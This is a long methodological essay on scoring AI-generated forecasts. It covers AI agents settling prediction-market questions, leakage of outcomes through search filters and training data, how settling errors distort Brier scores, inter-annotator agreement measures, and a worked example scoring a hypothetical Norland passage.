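Several agents can settle the same question and vote, but in one test the vote was only slightly more accurate than the best single model. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. All three models received the same search results, up to ten per question. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time.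 Always answering no would have been right 59% of the time.

If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But the models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, perhaps partly because the models shared evidence. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading the others.

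Agreement between the models was more useful for deciding which answers a person should check. The models were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions, and right on 97.9% of those. By these figures, the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest, so a person's time would be best spent there. Accuracy also varied by topic. It was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for cryptocurrency and companies.

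Questions that are difficult to settle may be hard to spot in advance. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), a study of disputed questions on Polymarket, found that language models were poor at predicting which questions would be disputed, though they were consistent in deciding the disputes afterwards.

### The FutureSearch study

The most detailed test of automatic settling comes from the company FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write questions about the last months of 2025 and settle them in January 2026. The agents wrote the questions before the outcomes were known, so hindsight couldn't influence the wording.

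#### Writing the questions

The system started from 2,500 texts: 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. It then worked in four stages:

1. An agent with web search proposed between one and seven draft questions per text, for a total of 14,073.
2. Another agent refined each draft by adding precise resolution criteria.
3. Further agents rated each question. To survive, a question had to get "great" for quality, "great" for lack of ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" for whether an agent would be able to settle it.
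4. A program grouped similar questions and a model removed duplicates.

Only 1,499 questions, or 11% of the drafts, were left. Outside forecasters reviewed a sample and still rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They considered another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

#### Settling them

Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, one of them with a different prompt from the other two. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided the answer. Where two of the three Gemini agents had agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time. The final answers were 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 annulled.

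An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, with some help from AI, taking an average of 13 minutes per question. The expert found four errors in the automatic answers. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled.

Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above 4 in 100 because they treated every error rate as equally likely before the check, which amounts to adding one error and one correct answer to the sample (5/102). The expert annulled three questions, so the same method estimates that 3.9% of questions needed annulling (1.1% to 8.4%). Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%.

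If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, the system should have annulled nearly 60, but it annulled five. Most of the faulty questions would therefore have stayed in the data with a yes or no answer. Only two of the 97 questions that the expert considered valid had the wrong answer, so the system was better at answering valid questions than at recognising invalid ones.

#### Why the agents failed

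The first cause of failure was events that didn't happen and that nobody would have reported if they had. An agent can safely conclude from a lack of news that the US hasn't attacked Greenland, but not that the US Treasury added fewer than five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the Treasury question wrong.

An empty search is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen when the search was more likely to find the event if it had. Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening. If the search would have found it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 2%. If the search would have found it only 40% of the time, the chance is still 20%. In the study, 71% of the answers were no, so this problem affects most of the data.

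The second cause was data that search engines don't reach, such as the sanctions list, which is a database that users have to query. Most agents that Bosse and colleagues knew of had trouble with forms and search boxes, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF files. The agents usually found the information anyway because other sites repeated it, but they sometimes misread those secondary sources.

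The third cause was a tendency not to annul questions. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing, and all five annulments came from Opus. Gemini tended to accept search extracts without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website between October and December. By January, nobody could tell from the current page what had been there in December. Gemini answered anyway, based on a "last updated" date in the right period. Depending on its prompt, Opus either identified the problem or looked up saved copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

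For a follow-up benchmark, FutureSearch removed 82 of the same 1,499 questions (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). Some had ambiguous criteria or a risk of a wrong answer, and others had outcomes that could have been known before the question was asked.

### Why 95% accuracy may not carry over to prose

The 95% applies to questions that had already passed a test of whether an agent could settle them. An annotator who applied that test to the Norland passage would discard some of the writer's predictions, and the score would describe only the clearest ones.

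Question writers can also choose events with good public records. But a chatbot's answer may make predictions that no search will settle, such as that a reader's employer will restructure or that a rash will clear up in two weeks. Even in international politics, which the press covers heavily, the raters in Lehner and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether about a fifth of the loosely worded events had happened.

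Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months almost always settled as no. An annotator who adds a three-month deadline to an undated forecast of this kind will therefore usually make it false, even if the writer expected the plan to take years.

Better models should reduce the errors from careless searching, but they can't settle a prediction whose outcome nobody recorded or supply criteria that the writer never implied. For prose, 95% is probably closer to a best case than to a typical result.

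### Two public graders

#### The All-In podcast project

The All-In podcast project, an unofficial experiment from 2025, comes closer to the task of scoring prose. It transcribes episodes of a business and politics podcast, identifies the speakers, and extracts their predictions. It stores the original quote and a cleaned-up version of each prediction. A language model with web search then grades the prediction as right, wrong, ambiguous, or, if not enough time has passed, inconclusive. The project has no probabilities, so it reports accuracy instead of Brier scores.

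The explanations are public, so readers can see where the grading went wrong. The page for an episode from December 2022, *E109* (2025), has several examples:

| What the speaker said | Grade | A better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recession will end around mid-2024 | Extracted twice, graded "ambiguous" once and "wrong" once | Count it once. Mark the claim of a recession false and annul the forecast of when it ends |
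| If Ron DeSantis keeps polling well, Donald Trump might not run | "Wrong", although DeSantis's polling weakened | Annul it, because the condition failed |
| Trump will be in the primaries, will have to debate DeSantis, and might win | "Right", although the debate never took place | Score the parts separately |
| "I'll set it at 35 years", a betting line on Sam Bankman-Fried's prison sentence | "Wrong", because the sentence was 25 years | Leave it out, because it only invites bets on either side |
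| I'm buying more Disney stock this year | "Right", using share prices up to November 2025 | Mark the forecast as inferred and fix its end date in advance |

Most of these errors arose before grading, when the extraction step repeated a prediction, merged several into one, or turned a remark into a forecast. The project had a second model grade the same list, which can't correct errors in the list itself.

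On the page for a December 2024 episode, *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback* (2025), one host's prediction was that xAI would expand from 100,000 AI chips to about a million within a year. With three weeks left, xAI appeared to be far short, but the grader correctly waited to score the prediction. The grader also counted a prediction that several hosts would go skiing together over the holidays. That one was easy to settle, but counting hosts' own travel plans lets them raise their accuracy figures with little effort.

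Undated predictions caused a more serious problem. One host said that Google would "eventually" put advertisements in its Gemini assistant, and another said that world spending on software would shrink to a tenth of its current level. The grader reasonably marked both inconclusive. But a prediction with no deadline can hardly ever be marked wrong, even though it may one day be marked right, so a speaker who leaves out dates will build up a record of mostly successes.

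#### WorldMonitor's scorecard

WorldMonitor, a website that publishes AI-generated forecasts about conflicts, markets and infrastructure, tried to avoid such problems by attaching criteria to every forecast at the start. *AI Forecasts*, its documentation page, describes two types. A "hard" forecast has a number that a program can check, such as a count of conflict events. A "judged" forecast has a written question for a language model to answer later. Both have deadlines, and a daily program settles the hard ones as yes, no or void.

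The hard forecasts are produced and settled using the same data feeds, so an error in a feed could affect both the prediction and the recorded outcome. According to the documentation, the first scorecard would leave out judged forecasts until someone had settled them. Those include forecasts about politics and military affairs, so an early score would mostly cover the topics that are easiest to measure.

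In July 2026 the site's founder published the results. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts, and promised that forecasts would keep their original probabilities. A notice added on 7 October withdrew the figures after an audit found three kinds of error:

- The system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decides them.
- It had counted some forecasts more than once.
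- It had scored some forecasts using a later probability than the one first published.

The third error can greatly change a score. If a forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.9 the day before the event, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, although readers who saw the first version got no benefit. Habib doesn't say how much each error changed the total.

The audit also casts doubt on Habib's July conclusion that the system was overconfident. Habib drew that conclusion because the scorecard showed that only about a fifth of the events the system put between 40% and 70% had happened. The program could have produced the same pattern from well-calibrated forecasts if it had recorded "no" for some events without checking them. The notice doesn't show whether more of the wrong outcomes were recorded as "yes" or "no".

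Even without these errors, 32 forecasts would have been a small and selective sample. The site had closed 124 entries and voided 92 of them because, according to Habib, their criteria were too vague to judge. Publishing the number of voids was good practice, since readers could not have known from the 0.202 alone that it covered only about a quarter of the closed entries.

### Leakage and hindsight

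The Disney example shows why the criteria should be fixed before the outcome is known. Otherwise, the grader can choose which months of share prices count. The person or model that picks predictions out of a text shouldn't know the outcomes either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news reports favour things that happened. They found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of one set of questions written from later news. One was whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

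The model under evaluation shouldn't have access to the outcome either. The safest method is to save its answers with a date and wait for the outcome. Leakage becomes a problem when someone wants results sooner and asks a model to write about last year as if it hadn't happened yet.

#### Leaks through search

Researchers often try to prevent leaks by limiting a search engine to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 old forecasting questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the rating, and it matched human ratings for only 76% of a sample.

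They describe four ways in which later information got through:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show new content. A 2016 article about North Korea had a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates on pages can be wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
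- Omissions can be informative. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war revealed that none had broken out by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 events from 2025 using different sets of pages. With pages that contained no later information, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244). With pages containing strong leaks, the score fell to 0.108. They chose questions for which Google had revealed the answer at least once, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

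The order of search results can reveal later information even when the pages themselves contain none. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

A frozen collection of documents is safer than a live search. Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,000 web pages for each question at the time they wrote the question. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.8 million dated news articles, shows the model only those from before the forecast date, and screens for text that reveals the outcome.

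#### Leaks through training data

Removing a model's search access doesn't hide an outcome it learned in training. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models what had happened in 1,300 prediction markets from 2023 and 2024. An answer scored 1 if the outcome and supporting facts were right, 0.5 if the outcome was right but the facts contained errors, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. Average scores by model and topic ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 and were highest for elections and economics.

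Leakage can raise one model's scores more than another's, and can raise scores more on some topics than on others. It can also lower scores, because a model may recall the wrong outcome with high confidence. An evaluator therefore can't correct for leakage by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

A model's published training cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November that year. The response denied any knowledge of one. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, the response gave the correct date, although this may have been a guess based on earlier reports. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

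### Early settling and missing outcomes

Some predictions can settle early in only one direction. "Norland will default by 2030" can come true next year, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. "The peg won't return this year" can fail as soon as the peg returns, but it can't come true until the year ends.

Scoring whatever has settled so far therefore gives a biased result. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events that could happen at any time in the next four years, and 60 of them eventually do. Its final Brier score will be 0.24. If 15 of the events happen in the first year, a score based on those 15 alone will be 0.16, and the model will look underconfident because every scored event happened.

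If a model is told that a test includes only questions that have already settled, it can also deduce some of the answers from that fact. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is in a 2025 test because it has already settled, the answer must be no. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in this way.

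Their solution is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. For prose, this means grouping predictions by deadline and scoring a group only after all its deadlines have passed, even if some predictions came true early. Undated predictions need either a deadline assigned by the annotator or a separate list.

Leaving out annulled predictions can bias a score, because they are rarely a random sample. If a company goes bankrupt and its data stop appearing, for example, optimistic forecasts about it may be annulled when they would otherwise have failed. A score should come with counts of the predictions that are settled, pending, annulled or too vague to score, so that readers can see how many are missing.

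### What settling errors do to a score

Even a small rate of settling errors can do great damage to the score of a good forecaster. Take one who always says 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. Its true Brier score is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Now suppose that whoever settles the predictions reverses 5% of the outcomes at random. The share recorded as true is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the measured score becomes

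0.905 × 0.05² + 0.095 × 0.95² = 0.088

The score is 85% worse, though the forecasts haven't changed. The forecaster also looks overconfident, because it said 95% and the records show 90.5%.

In general, if the forecaster always says p, the event happens with frequency q, and a share e of the outcomes are reversed at random, the expected change in the Brier score is

e(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For a forecaster who says 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the same 5% error rate raises the score only from 0.240 to 0.242. Random errors therefore worsen the scores of justifiably confident forecasters the most, and they narrow the gap between good and mediocre forecasters.

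The range of error rates in the FutureSearch study leaves a lot of uncertainty about the forecaster who says 0.95:

| Outcomes reversed | Share recorded as true | Measured Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0.048 |
| 1.6% | 93.6% | 0.060 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.088 |
| 9.8% | 86.2% | 0.127 |

This table overstates the effect of the study's own errors, because half of them were missed annulments. Counting only the two reversed answers among the 97 valid questions gives an error rate of 2.1% and a measured score of 0.064.

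Real errors may also lean in one direction. A settling agent that overlooks obscure events will record too many answers of no, which favours forecasters who predict that nothing will happen. If it misses 5% of the events that happen and makes no other mistakes, a forecaster who says 0.95 about events that happen 95% of the time gets a score of 0.090 instead of 0.0475. The score of a forecaster who says 0.05 about events that happen 5% of the time improves slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.045.

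If the errors are random and their rate is known, an analyst can recover the true frequency from the recorded one. In the example, the true frequency is (0.905 − 0.05)/(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.95. But to estimate the error rate, someone has to check a sample of predictions by hand, which takes about 22 hours for 100 predictions at 13 minutes each. The sample should include predictions on which all the agents agreed, since they can all make the same mistake. Even if the check finds no errors in 100 predictions, the true error rate could be about 3%, which would raise this forecaster's score from 0.048 to 0.072.

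## Measuring disagreement between annotators

Checking a sample by hand reveals the error rate only if the checker knows the right answer. With a loosely worded forecast, a second checker may reach a different answer without either of them having made a mistake. Annotators can disagree at five points:

| Question | Example from the Norland passage | How to measure disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a commitment? | Does "back in talks with the IMF" predict anything? | Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
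| Where does it begin and end? | Does (e) include the words "by summer"? | Overlap between the marked words |
| What does it mean? | Do routine consultations with the IMF count as talks? | How often the two readings lead to different outcomes |
| How probable does the text make it? | Does "will" mean 0.75, 0.9 or 1? | Spread of the implied probabilities |
| Did it come true? | Is an unconfirmed press report of talks enough? | Kappa or alpha |

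If two annotators agree 90% of the time at each of five points, given that they agreed at all the earlier ones, they will agree at all five on only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of predictions. Measuring agreement at each point separately shows where the disagreements arise.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label sentences at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 sentences contains a prediction:

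| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| First annotator: no | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

1. They agree on 20 + 60 sentences, so raw agreement is 0.80.
2. The first says yes to 32% of the sentences and the second to 28%. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.32 × 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.72 = 0.579 of the sentences by chance.
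3. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved: (0.80 − 0.579)/(1 − 0.579), or about 0.52.

With only 100 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

Raw agreement can be misleading when predictions are rare. If two annotators had each marked 12 of 100 sentences as predictions, with only two in common, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.05.

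Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the example above, alpha is 0.53. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that 0.2 against 0.8 counts as worse than 0.7 against 0.8. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, but this is only a convention.

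### Boundaries, probabilities and grades

Kappa doesn't work for the boundaries of a prediction, because nobody can count the stretches of text that neither annotator marked. Measuring the overlap between the marked spans works better. Suppose one annotator marks "back in talks with the IMF" and another marks "By summer the government, back in talks with the IMF". The spans have 6 and 10 words, with 6 in common, so the overlap is 2 × 6/(6 + 10) = 0.75. This score is fairly high even though the shorter span leaves out the deadline.

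The same formula can compare whole lists, once the evaluator decides how much overlap makes two spans the same prediction. If one annotator lists 8 predictions and another lists 10, with 6 in common, their agreement is 2 × 6/(8 + 10) = 0.67.

Agreement tends to fall as annotators describe a claim in more detail. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators of scientific papers reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim. Alpha was about 0.65 for the claim's subject and object, and 0.46 for the predicate that connects them. In a forecast, the predicate usually describes the event, so annotators may agree that a sentence contains a forecast but disagree about the predicted event.

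For implied probabilities, an evaluator can report the standard deviation for each prediction and the number of predictions with a wide gap, such as the 22 of 83 questions on which Stastny and Lehner's readers differed by at least 0.5. The spread also affects the Brier score. The average of the readers' squared errors equals the squared error of their average probability plus the variance of their answers:

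mean of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + variance of pᵢ

If two readers infer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 from the same text, their average is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Scoring each reader separately gives an average squared error of 0.41. Averaging the probabilities first therefore gives a better score to a text that readers interpret differently.

If outcomes have ordered grades, such as right, partly right and wrong, a weighted kappa penalises disagreements between the two extremes more than those between adjacent grades. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two human annotators and a model judged whether quotes supported 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. The model and one annotator never disagreed by more than one grade, so weighting raised their kappa from 0.86 to 0.91. A label such as "cannot be settled" isn't a grade on this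 scale, so it needs its own agreement figure.

### How often people and models agree

Even experts often disagree about what counts as a claim. In *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), two experts labeled 816 sentences from US governors' speeches as containing a factual claim or not. Their kappa was 0.69 on the speeches and 0.58 on 140 tweets about COVID-19. Most of the disagreements on the speeches were about whether a sentence was specific enough to check. For example, "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" might express admiration or refer to published rankings.

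Practice improves agreement between annotators. Metropolitansky and Larson report that their annotators' alpha rose from 0.44 when they started practising to 0.72 in the last round, after they had discussed their disagreements. Alpha was 0.86 for labels that the annotators felt confident about.

When people check whether claims are true, they disagree most about missing evidence. In *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. But where at least one clinician had answered "not supported" or "not addressed", agreement was only 31–51%, depending on the type of text. Annotators have to make the same kind of judgement when they use an absence of news reports to decide whether a forecast came true.

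Recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The broadest test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), repeated 14 text-labelling tasks from political science. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. The table below also includes *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which tracks what chatbots do with a claim after a user objects, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines what research papers report about their annotators.

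| Study | Measure | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, speeches | Kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 (GPT-4) |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Kappa | 0.85 | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *Who Annotates in NLP?* | Alpha | 0.59 | 0.61 (best model) |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with higher human agreement | Alpha | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
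| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with lower human agreement | Alpha | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The last two rows leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The figures aren't directly comparable across studies, because they depend on the number of labels and how common each one is. In the study of chatbots' claims, merging four labels into two raised the kappa between the model and people from 0.52 to 0.67.

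The choice of annotator also affects how often a model appears to agree with humans. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims and with another on 90–95%, though the annotators labelled different samples. One person's labels are therefore a poor standard for judging a model.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models mostly disagree about the same texts that people do. On the tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three human annotators were unanimous and 25% when the annotators were split. An evaluator can therefore use disagreement between models to choose which passages a person should read.

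On one task, clearer, revised instructions raised agreement between the three annotators from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. The annotators relabelled the same texts, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with them.

### When the annotators are copies of one model

A model that gives a passage the same label ten times may still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the first of two options will agree with itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge with a severe bias of this kind can have an alpha above 0.95 between repeated runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly found that each model's essay scores were wrong in its own consistent direction, so repeating the grading only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

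Low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement, because it means that some of the answers are wrong or the text is unclear. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61% of the cases.

Ni and colleagues compared repetition with variety. When they ran GPT-4 11 times with the same basic prompt, it was unanimous on 58% of the sentences but right on only 84% of those. They then asked it to approach each sentence in three ways:

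1. Answer directly.
2. Separate the facts from the opinions, then decide whether the facts can be checked.
3. Argue both sides, then judge the arguments twice, with their order reversed the second time.

All three approaches agreed on 49% of the sentences, and GPT-4 was right on 98.5% of those. The two experts averaged 94.9% accuracy on the same sentences, even though the correct answers came from their own later discussion. On the remaining sentences, GPT-4 was right only 75% of the time and the experts were right 91% of the time.

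Using different models helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. They all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. With independent errors, it would have been over 99.9%. By the same formula, the three models in Kota's test of settling prediction markets, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, were worth only about 1.3 to 1.5 votes.

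Kohli's figures depend on treating the majority view of 100 people as correct, even for items that divided them. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared the answers from a panel of models with the full distribution of human answers. On three tasks, 32 models matched that distribution about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

Shared errors are especially troublesome when a model grades text from its own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistake, which particularly inflated the scores of related models. If the model that wrote the Norland passage was wrong about what the IMF does, a judge from the same family may accept the error when it settles (e).

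### A dispute over Heinlein

Some disagreements are about what a sentence means, and using better annotators wouldn't remove them. Arb Research's grading of old predictions, which Spicer later tried to automate, is a good example. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how Arb graded hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and offered $5 for each entry it changed after a complaint. Heinlein did worst, with about 35% of his predictions correct.

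In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb graded this as wrong, taking it to mean that ordinary people would travel in space. A reader objected that any space travel should count, and that Heinlein had written this eight years before the first satellite. The person who collected the data pointed to the surrounding passage, in which a frail old woman lives on the Moon. The reader looked it up and accepted that it favoured Arb's reading, but thought Heinlein could still argue that he had meant any space travel.

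The data collector and the reader never agreed on another of Heinlein's lines from 1949: "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Heinlein added that it would be yours when you paid for it. The data collector took this as a forecast of cheap tickets for consumers. The reader took it as a conditional forecast that the technology would be available once someone, perhaps a government, was willing to pay. Heinlein's 1965 comment that "we are paying for it" suggests that government spending counted. But that reading could also make the forecast wrong, since nobody has yet travelled to another planet.

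Both people knew the text and understood each other's arguments. Training could raise the annotators' kappa by teaching them all to choose the same reading, but Heinlein's sentence would still be just as ambiguous.

### Noise or a sign of vagueness

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each item has a right label, which annotators sometimes miss and adjudication can recover. For example, Ni and colleagues' experts met to agree on final labels. In *Peerify* (2026), two models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person decided the cases on which they differed. The person didn't know which model had given which label and could reject both. This method catches mistakes with little human effort, but it misses any that both models make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) similarly notes that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction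 to detect.

Others treat disagreement as evidence that the text is vague. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label, and that forcing them into a category can increase agreement while making the labels less valid. If an adjudicator chose one reading of Heinlein's C.O.D. line, the prediction would get a definite grade that its wording doesn't support.

*VeriTrail* (2025) reviewed claims on which annotators disagreed and found that some of the disagreements came from errors and others from reasonable differences in interpretation. The Heinlein discussion includes an example of an error. Arb had graded as correct a forecast that a central computer would control all aircraft, and the data collector agreed that this grade was a mistake.

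To test whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from vague text, the evaluator can show each annotator the other's reasons. If one of them recognises a mistake, the evaluator should correct the label. If each still thinks their own reading is reasonable, the evaluator should record both readings. Without this check, careless annotation could make a clear text look vague, or a vague text could get a score that is too precise.

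### Carrying disagreement into the score

Once the evaluator has corrected the mistakes, the remaining disagreements should appear in the final result:

1. Keep every annotator's labels, including the implied probabilities.
2. Combine them into sets of labels that one reasonable person could hold.
3. Compute the score under each set. If a model extracts the predictions, repeat this for several runs, since its list may change.
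4. Resample the documents and annotators to see how much the score depends on which ones the study happened to use.
5. Report a main score, the range across label sets, and the uncertainty from resampling.

In step 2, each reading has to keep its own probability and outcome. In the earlier example, the crown falls by 2%. A reader who counts any fall might put (c) at 0.8. One who requires a fall of 5% might put it at 0.5 and would score the outcome as false, for a squared error of 0.25. Combining the first reader's probability with the second reader's outcome would give 0.64, which is not the score under either reading.

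Some choices apply to the whole project. For example, three readings of "will", two ways of splitting sentences and two rules for unclear outcomes require 12 runs to cover every combination. Other ambiguities affect only one prediction each, and running every combination of these soon becomes impractical. For a simple proportion, Nakamura and colleagues find the range by counting all the ambiguous items as 0 and then all of them as 1. If 24 of 40 predictions came true, 10 didn't and 6 are ambiguous, the share that came true is between 60% and 75%.

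The same idea works for the Brier score when only the outcome is in dispute. Suppose the 34 clear predictions have an average squared error of 0.15, and the six ambiguous ones each have an implied probability of 0.8. Each ambiguous prediction has an error of 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't, so the overall score is between 0.13 and 0.22. Dropping the six would give 0.15 and hide most of the uncertainty. This treatment probably also suits questions on which settling agents disagree, such as the 131 in the FutureSearch study, if a person can't find a clear answer either.

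Two sets of labels can give similar proportions but different Brier scores. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a model labelled 33 of 99 claims as supported, and human checking found 37. The two disagreed about individual claims, but most of the differences cancelled out in the totals. They wouldn't cancel in a Brier score, because each outcome is compared with its own probability. If a text gives one event a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only the first happens, the score is 0.01. Swapping the two outcomes raises the score to 0.81, although the share of events that happened is still 50%.

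The rule for combining grades can matter as much as the grades themselves. A group of volunteers graded 105 predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* compares four ways of deciding which ones count as true:

| Rule | Predictions counted as true |
|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median grade of 1 | 6 |
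| Average grade below 2 | 8 |
| Most common grade of 1 | 14 |

Graders' standards can produce even larger differences. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, but Luu, in *futurist predictions*, checked a Wikipedia list cited in support of that figure and found that 7% of its predictions were accurate. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, one group of graders marked 30% of his predictions for 2009 true and 57% false, and graders consistently found just over 10% impossible to decide.

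For step 4, the evaluator draws the same number of documents at random, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. The evaluator does the same with the annotators, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. The evaluator should draw whole documents because predictions in the same document often depend on the same events. If the crown recovers, several forecasts in the Norland passage may fail together.

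Kohli resampled the test items but not the judges, and notes that the resulting interval applies only to the nine models used as judges. Resampling the annotators as well addresses this, but it requires more than a few annotators. With three, a single annotator supplies all the labels in a ninth of the draws. A small project should instead report a separate score from each annotator's labels.

To compare two models, the evaluator should apply the same label rules and the same resampled annotators to both, and report the difference between their scores for each resulting set of labels. Model A might score between 0.14 and 0.22 and model B between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the labels. Those ranges overlap, but if A is 0.03 better under every set of labels, annotator disagreement doesn't affect which model scores better.

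## Computing a score and seeing what moves it

By late June both deadlines in the Norland example have passed, so an evaluator can score the passage. Norland gave up its peg, so (a) is true. The January increase took rates to 8.5%, not 9%, so (b) is false. The passage's factual precision is therefore 50%.

As for the forecasts, suppose readers put (c) at 0.7, taking it to mean a fall of at least 1%, and (e) at 0.95. The crown fell, but the IMF talks never started. The evaluator annuls (d), because nobody can settle fairly whether importers suffered first, and leaves out (f), because the readers never agreed on what a weak position is. That leaves two squared errors:

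B = [(0.7 − 1)² + (0.95 − 0)²]/2 = (0.09 + 0.9025)/2 ≈ 0.50

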